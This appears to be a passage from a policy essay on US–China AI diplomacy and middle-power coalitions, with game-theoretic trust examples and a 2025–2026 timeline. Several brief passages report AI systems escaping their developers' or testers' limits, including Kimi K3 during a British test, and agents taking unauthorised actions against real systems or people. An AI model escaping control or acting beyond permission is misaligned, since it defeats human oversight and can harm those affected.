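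That depends on whether leaders agree with them about the danger. Trump's slogan suggests that he might value winning alone more than a joint halt. If racing alone is worth 5 and the other numbers stay the same, the expected value of racing is $5t + 2(1-t)$, or $2 + 3t$, which is more than the $4t$ from halting even when $t$ is 1. A government with these preferences would race even if it were certain that its rival would not, so better information about the rival would not change its choice. It would halt only if somebody penalised racing or persuaded it that winning alone is more dangerous than it thinks.

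Distrust can also lead a government to take a risk it knows is terrible. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, American leaders believe they have a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it. They also believe that if they hold back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which they consider as bad as losing control. So they go ahead. If Beijing could convince them that the chance of China building it was only 5%, they would have reason to stop.

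This model can represent both claims about American pressure. Suppose chip controls reduce both of China's payoffs from racing by half a point. Beijing then needs to be only 50% sure of American restraint, instead of 67%, to restrain itself. If it was already 60% sure, it now stops racing, as those who believe in strength predict. But if Beijing takes the controls as proof that Washington intends to win, its confidence might fall to 40%, and it would keep racing.

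The controls work in this example only because they make racing worse than restraint. If Chinese companies lose the chips whatever Beijing decides, the controls reduce the value of every outcome, and Beijing's best choice may not change. A growing lead could also convince an American president that he would win quickly and safely. He might then begin to value racing alone at 5, and Beijing would be right not to trust him.

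### What a broker or a coalition could change

A broker could help by giving each government better information. Suppose Beijing starts out 50% sure that Washington is restraining itself, and an inspector from a third country then finds no breach. If the inspector would have caught 60% of breaches and never raises a false alarm, Beijing should now be

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4} \approx 71\%$$

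sure, which is enough for restraint in the first example. An inspector who missed four breaches in ten could therefore still prevent a race. Early warning, which makes being cheated less costly, would also help. If restraining alone were worth 1 instead of 0, the required confidence would fall from two-thirds to a half.

A coalition could penalise racing. A penalty of 1 lowers both racing payoffs by 1 and reduces the required confidence to one-third. A penalty of 2 makes restraint the better choice at almost any level of trust. If racing alone is worth 5, trust makes no difference unless the penalty is more than 1. With a penalty of 1.5, each government would need to be more than 50% sure the other will show restraint.

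Katzke and Futerman doubt that penalties would work because, they argue, no realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when national survival is at stake, and an embargo by middle powers is small compared with that. They have more confidence in verification, and expect shared fear of a race to make enforcement largely unnecessary. Their argument therefore favours a broker such as Singapore over the economic pressure that Conjecture and ControlAI propose, but only if both superpowers already prefer a joint halt to winning. If either prefers winning, a broker can do little, and the coalition needs a penalty large enough to deter it.

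Inspectors also need to see enough to confirm that a country is complying, but what they see might help its enemies, a problem Katzke and Futerman take from research on arms control. Inspections are easiest to accept when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and has little connection to the rest of the economy. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition. They think a superintelligence project would be different, because it would need the largest data centres, and governments could keep these separate from the computers that run military AI. This seems optimistic, because it is hard to tell from outside what a data centre is doing. They also acknowledge that more efficient training, or training spread across many sites, would make a project easier to hide.

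In the model, each country chooses once between two options, while real governments can slow down a little, watch what happens and respond. Repeated choices would normally make cooperation easier, because a government that cheats loses future cooperation, but they help less if one country could win permanently. The model also gives both countries the same payoffs, although China has far fewer chips, and treats each government as a single decision-maker. It leaves out other countries, even though they would suffer as much as anyone from a war or an uncontrolled AI system.

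The model's assumption about what Chinese leaders want may also be wrong. If they care mainly about economic growth, they aren't in a race for military dominance.

### American moves and Chinese responses since 2022

Since 2022, China has not consistently become less willing to discuss AI safety after new American restrictions. The record therefore only partly supports the idea that American pressure makes Beijing refuse to cooperate.

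| Date | What the United States did | What China did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | Condemned the controls and filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization in December |
| October 2023 | Tightened the chip controls | Launched its Global AI Governance Initiative the next day, then attended the Bletchley summit two weeks later |
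| February 2025 | Vance dismissed AI safety as a topic in Paris; the US refused to sign the summit statement | Signed the statement and presented CnAISDA |
| July 2025 | Published an action plan for winning the AI race | Proposed WAICO three days later |
| September 2026 | Agreed to an AI dialogue and an incident channel | Agreed to the same |
| 16–17 November 2026 | Restricted Chinese companies' access to chips in foreign data centres | Threatened countermeasures |
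| 19 November 2026 | Trump opposed global AI rules but discussed guardrails | Xi called for coordination and human control |

The chip controls affected what China said about AI governance. In its 2023 initiative, the government opposed "exclusive groups" and attempts to disrupt the AI supply chain through unilateral coercion. But China attended the Bletchley summit and signed its declaration.

The events of 2025 fit a different pattern, in which China took advantage of American neglect. At the Paris summit, Vance dismissed safety and warned other countries against technology deals with authoritarian governments, while China presented itself as a responsible partner. In July, the American action plan called for stronger enforcement of chip controls and for countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Three days later, Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in Shanghai and warned that AI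 could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Chinese officials must have prepared the proposal well before they read the action plan, so the timing does not show that the plan prompted it.

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Washington had by then loosened some of its controls and allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China under certain conditions, but in September the licensed chips had still not shipped. China had received very little, so this was probably not a good test of whether easing the controls would build trust.

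In the summer of 2026, several AI systems escaped the limits their developers or testers had set, which made the danger harder for either government to dismiss. US and Chinese officials then met in New York before Xi's state visit in September. They discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. In Washington, Xi again urged that AI stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

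The two leaders nevertheless agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about incidents. Their governments used different names for the dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called it a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the leaders had agreed on the American term. The difference is minor, but the governments will have to agree on what counts as an "incident" for the channel to work.

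### The chip rule and the Shenzhen meeting

On 16 November, as Trump left for Asia, the US Commerce Department announced a rule to restrict the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Data centres anywhere in the world will need an American licence to provide companies headquartered in China with large amounts of computing power from advanced chips. Exporters will also need licences to send such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The department cited a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sent to these countries would end up in China, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). The Straits Times expected the rule to hurt Chinese companies because they train models in data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand (*US to curb China's access to AI chips*, 2026).

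The next day, China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of using national security as a pretext and promised to take any countermeasures it considered necessary. The leaders still met on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had both shown a strong interest in superintelligence but had not gone into how to define it. The talks also covered about $60 billion in tariff reductions and Chinese purchases of American farm products.

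Xi said that China and the United States should communicate and coordinate more, prevent AI risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's Russian-language account of the meeting. He then told the United States to act correctly on Taiwan if it wanted to avoid serious turmoil in the relationship. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global regulation that could control or constrain AI.

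Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced the most specific result, telling CNBC on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how the new agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Taking part could mean as little as an officer approving a hundred targets in a minute.

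### What these dates can show about cause

The sequence is good evidence that Chinese leaders can be angry about chip controls and still discuss AI risks. China attended Bletchley and agreed to an incident channel during four years of controls, and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite a new rule three days earlier.

Distrust may still limit what China is willing to accept, even if it doesn't stop Chinese officials from joining talks. Nothing agreed in September or November seems to require either country to open a laboratory, share a model or limit a training run. China might have offered more if it did not suspect the United States of trying to hold it back. But it might equally have refused inspections anyway, since it tried to make inspections harder in the nuclear test ban talks, long before any country restricted exports of AI chips.

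The strength argument has a similar problem. China agreed to talk while the United States was ahead, but the United States was also ahead in 2022, when there was no such agreement. By 2026, Chinese models were much closer to the frontier, AI systems had caused alarming incidents, and the two countries had a trade truce to protect. China had also shown that it could restrict rare earth exports, so Chinese strength may have influenced Washington's decision to talk as much as American strength influenced Beijing's.

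It is also risky to treat every American move as a message to China. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that the administration was divided over how to regulate foreign sales of advanced chips when the November rule came out. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026). Bessent, who announced the understanding on military AI, heads the Treasury, which had just helped to tighten the controls. Beijing could take this as a deliberate mix of pressure and dialogue, or as a sign that Washington has no single policy.

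Nobody can observe what China would have done without the controls. A better test would be a large and lasting change in American policy, such as actually delivering advanced chips in return for a specific safety measure. If China accepted the measure and kept to it, the controls were probably an obstacle. If it took the chips and offered nothing, the complaint about distrust would look more like a bargaining tactic. It would also help to know whether Chinese officials cite the controls when they reject safety proposals in private, where they have less reason to tailor their words to an American audience.

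### Whether direct talks leave room for other countries

The 2026 talks make a third-country mediator less necessary. Trump and Xi met three times that year, and their officials could speak without going through Geneva or Singapore. The November rule showed how little say other countries have. Five countries now need American licences to import chips. They include Singapore, the most plausible broker, and three members of WAICO: Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule also gives Washington more control over rented computing power, one of the few supplies that countries such as Malaysia could have offered Beijing in return for safety tests.

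But the US and China have agreed on little of substance, which leaves work that other countries could do. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press before the September summit that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible. She thought Trump and Xi only needed to "create political space" by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries, and they have now more or less done that. Besides helping to define an incident, British or Singaporean officials could draft a description of what a human must be able to see and refuse before a weapon fires.

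Other countries will also have information to report through the channel, as Britain's AI Security Institute did when Kimi K3 escaped. If another Chinese model escaped during a British test and copies reached American networks, it would be unclear whether Britain should warn China, the United States or both. The US and Chinese governments could agree to accept reports from outside institutes and acknowledge them within a few hours. This would require little of them and give British testers a direct route to Chinese officials, which could lead to questions about why the developer had not found the problem first.

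Direct talks could also collapse. China suspended climate and military talks with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to the island. Xi's warning in Shenzhen about Taiwan suggests that China could suspend the AI dialogue too. Talks hosted by a third country, or technical meetings between safety institutes, might continue when the presidents are not speaking. A government that wants to provide this backup has to build the contacts while relations are good.

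Trump's opposition to global rules creates another opening, because Xi can support such rules without much risk that he will have to follow them. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI while Trump publicly rejects guardrails. The governments Beijing is courting could ask it to follow at home the global rules it supports. If they asked China to test whether people can still shut a model down, it could not use the United States' refusal to sign as an excuse, because it can run a domestic test without US agreement.

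## Whether the other countries can act together

A government that asks China to test whether people can shut a model down should expect to be asked whether it requires that test at home, and almost no middle power does. Schwab and colleagues examined the AI rules of nineteen countries and the European Union in June and July 2026 and found few binding duties on the companies that build general-purpose models. Most of these governments also want things from Washington or Beijing that matter more to them than Chinese testing.

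### What twenty middle powers require

The sample runs from rich allies of the United States, such as Japan, Britain and Germany, to Kenya, Nigeria and Peru. Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and ministry websites for rules in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models, banning particular uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They normally made one record for each relevant section of a document, noting who had the duty and whether it was legally binding. They also recorded when a completed search found nothing in an area. An AI model proposed many of the entries, a researcher checked each against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every country.

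A review of twenty jurisdictions found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 of the provisions, or 22%, are in binding law, and 44 of those are from the EU and Brazil. Eleven of the jurisdictions have at least one provision in each of the four areas, but only the EU, Britain, Australia, Japan and Brazil have more than one in each.

The EU, and probably South Korea, legally require developers to evaluate their models. The study's abstract names only the EU, but its detailed results also count Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 AI law. The two laws would cover different companies. The EU's threshold is $10^{25}$ computing operations, while South Korea's is $10^{26}$, with two further conditions. A Chinese model trained with $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations would normally face the EU's stricter duties but fall below South Korea's threshold.

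The requests that outsiders might make of China are even rarer in their own rules.

| Possible request to China | What the twenty jurisdictions have |
|---|---|
| Developers must evaluate their models | Binding in the EU and apparently South Korea |
| Test whether people can stop or override a system | Four provisions, three in the Australian state of New South Wales and one in India |
| Test how much a model would help an attacker | Two provisions, in the EU's voluntary code and the British institute's methods |
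| Developers must report serious incidents | Binding only in the EU |

The other countries also describe loss of control in different ways, so there is no common foreign standard for China to copy. Ethics guidelines in the United Arab Emirates say AI should not hurt or deceive people autonomously. New South Wales asks about limits on self-replication and a real-time kill switch, India wants human approval for critical actions, and the EU's code specifies when developers should not proceed.

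These gaps weaken any joint demand. China already requires companies to pass a security assessment before launching a public chatbot, even if the assessment covers the wrong dangers. Its diplomats could fairly point out that Britain and Japan have no such law. The countries that pressed China to stop nuclear testing in the 1990s were in a better position because most had already renounced nuclear weapons.

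A testing duty can bind foreign companies, so a country with no frontier developer could still have reason to impose one. The EU applies its duty to any company that sells in Europe, and other large markets could do the same. Britain has a further reason to legislate, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

The survey may make some countries look less serious than they are, because Schwab and colleagues coded legal texts and did not observe what companies do. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". They also left out military rules and built their categories partly from the EU's AI Act, which helps the EU look complete. Still, an informal Japanese practice would be hard for Chinese regulators to copy or for other governments to cite.

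Some of the gap would be fairly easy to close. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. Across ten test runs, Britain's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen events in which AI agents took unauthorised actions against real systems or people, but it cannot order a developer to fix the model. If Parliament gave the institute the power to delay a release in Britain, British ministers could ask Beijing for something they already required of American companies.

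If Brazil and Kenya, both members of WAICO, passed their draft laws on AI providers, they could ask China to match those laws. Passing them may take a while, since Brazil's bill has been before its legislature for more than three years, and experts in Chile do not expect a similar bill there to pass in its present form.

### What governments want from AI

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made the best-known case for a middle-power coalition at Davos in January 2026. He said the international order had suffered "a rupture, not a transition", and called on middle powers to coordinate against economic coercion. The University of Bath's *The UK and Canada* records that he received a standing ovation. He wanted coalitions to form issue by issue, among countries with enough in common to act. On AI, he worried that countries would have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers", meaning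 the superpowers and the giant cloud companies. A country could solve that problem of dependence without making any Chinese model safer.

Five months later, policy advisers and campaigners met at the British High Commission in Ottawa to discuss the International AI Safety Report. BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* describes broad support for a new authority over AI companies, independent of both superpowers. One adviser saw little meaningful follow-up to Carney's speech and said that if Carney called for a pause in AI development, "nothing would happen". The adviser wanted a coalition because Canada had so little leverage alone. That week, according to reports from the G7 summit in France, Carney agreed that the United States could lead an AI coalition.

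More encouragingly, a participant who had recently visited California told the meeting that some people working on frontier models there were very worried about the speed of development and wanted middle powers "to step up to the plate". This account is second-hand and anonymous, and it concerns American laboratories. If Chinese developers privately felt the same way, a foreign testing rule might give them an excuse to slow down.

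Governments have spent most of their money on computing power and domestic models. Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026) reports the British version of this policy. Brookings describes several others:

- Japan's Noetra project, with 44 investors, is building models for robots and factories. It plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so Washington could still interrupt it.
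- South Korea pays domestic groups to compete at building models, and four Korean models from the first half of 2026 made Epoch AI's list of notable systems.
- The European Commission invited bids in July 2026 for up to seven very large AI data centres, with up to €10 billion of public money. Five American companies may spend more than $700 billion in 2026.

Brookings thinks these countries could achieve more by combining Japanese robotics, Korean memory chips and European customers. It proposes that governments make binding commitments to buy from one another's companies, because EU public bodies already spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services. The commitments are meant to preserve a choice of suppliers, but the same contracts could require any AI supplier, including a Chinese one, to publish tests for loss of control. This would let the countries make a common demand, backed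 by their spending, without a treaty.

Rivalry among the partners makes it harder for them to act together. Brookings notes that EU members compete over where to put data centres and whose national champion should lead, and that Japan and South Korea have unresolved disputes over trust and technology transfer. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) gives the example of Japan's 2019 restrictions on exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which led South Korea to build up its own suppliers. Liu also reports that Germany and South Korea purified about 69% of China's silicon. They could use that as leverage only if neither took the other's Chinese customers.

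Britain is the country most often proposed as an organiser. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that other middle powers increasingly see the need to cooperate, and urges Britain to help. The British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, had already said in April that other countries were keen to learn from the AI Security Institute, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. She added that this work should not weaken Britain's "deep, close and enduring relationship" with the United States. In November, Britain and Norway issued a joint statement covering computing power, defence, AI security and international governance. A series of such agreements could get countries used to cooperating, but it would not present Beijing with a single shared request.

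### What Washington can offer and withhold

The United States has its own coalition, Pax Silica, to secure the AI supply chain and resist Chinese economic coercion. Brookings counts 24 signatories, including the EU, which joined despite earlier French opposition. It also reports a draft State Department letter about "duplicative initiatives", which suggests Washington may not welcome a separate group doing similar work.

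Membership in Pax Silica does not prevent a country from talking to China about safety. Japan could belong for the sake of its chip industry and still support a joint request for Chinese testing. But the group was built partly to resist China, so if the same 24 signatories made the request, Beijing would probably treat it as another form of containment.

Most allies also depend on American technology. Five American companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to ARY News. Allies can lose access suddenly, as they did when Anthropic suspended two models in June 2026. Brookings expects the United States to react in some way even to a carefully framed middle-power project. It could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, impose tariffs on chips, or use its security relationships to discourage governments from taking part.

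Carney met Xi Jinping in Beijing four days before the Davos speech and agreed to lower some trade barriers. Later that month, Donald Trump threatened a 100% tariff on Canadian goods if Canada made a deal with China. After facing that threat over electric cars and canola, Carney has to think carefully before offering Beijing anything in return for AI tests.

The dependence is mutual, since American companies need European, Japanese and Korean supplies. But Brookings advises against threatening to withhold them, because that would provoke the confrontation its strategy is meant to avoid. A coalition that followed this advice would keep American goodwill but give up most of the economic pressure that Conjecture and ControlAI want to apply to both superpowers.

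Some governments have already chosen a side. The United Arab Emirates became the first international partner in Stargate, the American data-centre project, and in Chatham House's view it aligned itself from a position of strength. Hass (2025) warns that it would be dangerous for Southeast Asian countries to appear to side exclusively with one power. He suggests that they tell both superpowers that heavy regulation or capricious decisions would discourage long-term investment in their technology. This is sensible advice for a country that wants investment, but a government that follows it will be slow to demand new safety tests from either side.

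### What China offers

Chinese companies give away models that are close to the frontier. A hospital in Brazil or a ministry in Indonesia can run one for little more than the cost of the computers. Richer countries benefit too. Brookings recommends keeping open-weight models as a fallback in case the US government restricts access to American models, and many of the best candidates are Chinese.

This divides countries on the most important safety question about open weights. A government worried about engineered viruses would want Chinese developers to withhold their most capable models, while one afraid of losing access to American AI would want those models to stay available. Britain could want both. Countries could agree more easily on testing before release, because it would affect only models that failed, but the coalition would then have to decide what to do with those models.

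Trade creates similar divisions. China installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024 and had about 4.5 times as many in operation as Japan. Countries that buy Chinese machines, sell cars to China or need its rare earths all have something to lose, but some have much more to lose than others. Germany is in some respects more exposed than Britain because of its carmakers, while Australia's iron ore gives it some protection.

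These differences matter because every country would benefit from safer Chinese models whether or not it helped bring them about. Suppose ten countries would each gain 100 units if China adopted a testing requirement, and each country that joins a request raises the chance of success by two percentage points. Joining then adds an expected 2 units for the country that joins and 20 for the group. If each member would lose 5 units to Chinese retaliation, each country does better by staying out, although all ten would be better off if they all joined.

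A conditional promise can solve this. If the request goes ahead only once all ten countries have signed, each signature decides whether the group gets a 20-point increase or nothing, so a country gains 20 by signing and loses 5. The 20% thresholds in the coercive plan work the same way. But one very exposed country can block the request. If Germany would lose 25 from retaliation, it will not sign, and the other nine would need a rule that lets them proceed without it. Asking for something mild would also help, because Beijing is less likely to punish a request for published test results than a threat to cut off supplies.

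### Backing Washington in return for access

Forethought recommends that middle powers bargain mainly with the United States. It expects American companies to build superintelligence and leave allied economies far behind, but thinks the United States still needs allies to beat China. It therefore proposes that Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the EU support American foreign policy, host data centres and keep supplying chips, on condition that their companies and armed forces get frontier models on fair terms.

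To make the bargain credible, the other countries need an alternative, and China is the only one Forethought sees. If Washington refused access, they would threaten to sell chips and chipmaking machines to China instead. Later, they might even demand kill switches on American data centres. Forethought admits that the threat to supply China is far outside what governments would consider today.

The plan conflicts with brokering. Under Tran's theory, a broker is useful because neither superpower regards it as the other's agent. A country that supports American policy diplomatically and militarily loses that advantage with Beijing, and if it also threatens to switch sides, it will worry Washington.

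The inspector in the trust example shows how much this could matter. One who would catch 60% of American breaches raised Beijing's confidence in American restraint from 50% to 71%, just above the two-thirds it needed. Now suppose Beijing thinks there is an even chance that a pro-American inspector would hide a breach. The inspector would then report only 30% of breaches, and a clean report would leave Beijing

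$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.7} \approx 59\%$$

sure, which is too low. The inspection would be just as thorough, but it would no longer prevent the race.

The fallback also works against safety. Threatening to supply China with better chips gives Beijing a reason to offer middle powers cheap access to its models, but not to test those models. If the countries carried out the threat, they would give up the delay that export controls impose on China and get only that access in return.

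Forethought sees some safety benefits in stronger middle powers, which might press both superpowers to slow down. It thinks they should demand a pause if the United States seems about to dominate the world. But it concedes that having a greater number of powerful countries could make war and reckless competition more likely. If countries divided the work, some might still be able to act as brokers. Japan and Britain could bargain for access while Singapore or Switzerland kept closer contacts with Beijing. The aligned countries would have to let the brokers speak for themselves, and Washington would have to tolerate the arrangement.

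### What leaders took to Beijing

European and Canadian leaders had several opportunities to make the same request in person. The EU held a summit in Beijing in July 2025, and Emmanuel Macron visited that December. Carney, Britain's then prime minister Keir Starmer and German chancellor Friedrich Merz each visited in January or February 2026.

The best-known results concerned trade, travel and climate. The EU and China issued a joint climate statement and agreed on a way to deal with delays in rare-earth exports. Carney let in up to 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year at a low tariff, and China agreed to cut its tariffs on Canadian canola. Starmer obtained a lower tariff on Scotch whisky and visa-free travel for British visitors. Merz had to consider the interests of carmakers and other exporters.

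These headlines show how many other requests an AI test would have to compete with, though they do not rule out a private conversation about AI safety or a smaller agreement between officials. Each leader came home with a concession that Beijing could later withdraw, which makes it riskier to raise an unwelcome subject at the next meeting.

France has shown that AI can be a separate topic in these talks. When Xi visited Paris in May 2024, he and Macron issued a joint declaration on AI and global governance that acknowledged AI's risks and supported international cooperation. The declaration did not commit Chinese companies to any particular test, but French officials can cite it when they raise the subject again. They could ask whether the assessment that Chinese models must pass before launch will cover loss of control, and British, Canadian, German and EU officials could ask the same question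 in the same words. Beijing might answer all five politely but without substance, though it would know that France was not alone in asking.

### Britain's turn at the G20

Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027. Chatham House's *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy* (2026) urges the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to use the presidency and other openings to build "coalitions of the willing". A later Chatham House article, *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), says Britain has a chance to lead on guardrails against loss of control of AI, but needs the United States and China on board.

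The G20 is a better place than most to find out whether middle powers agree. Its members include the EU, Japan, South Korea, India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa as well as both superpowers, so a Chinese delegate would hear a request on AI safety from many of China's trading partners at once. But the G20 works by consensus, so either superpower could remove a binding duty from the final text, and Trump opposes global AI rules. Britain could still ask a smaller group of members to adopt a common test and invite China to join.

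Britain first has to decide what rules it wants. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should cover. The British institute already has methods for testing frontier models. Ministers could make one of these compulsory for the most capable models sold in Britain, then bring it to the G20 as a law already in force. South Africa, which had no rules in any of the four areas when Schwab and colleagues checked, could then adopt it without designing its own.
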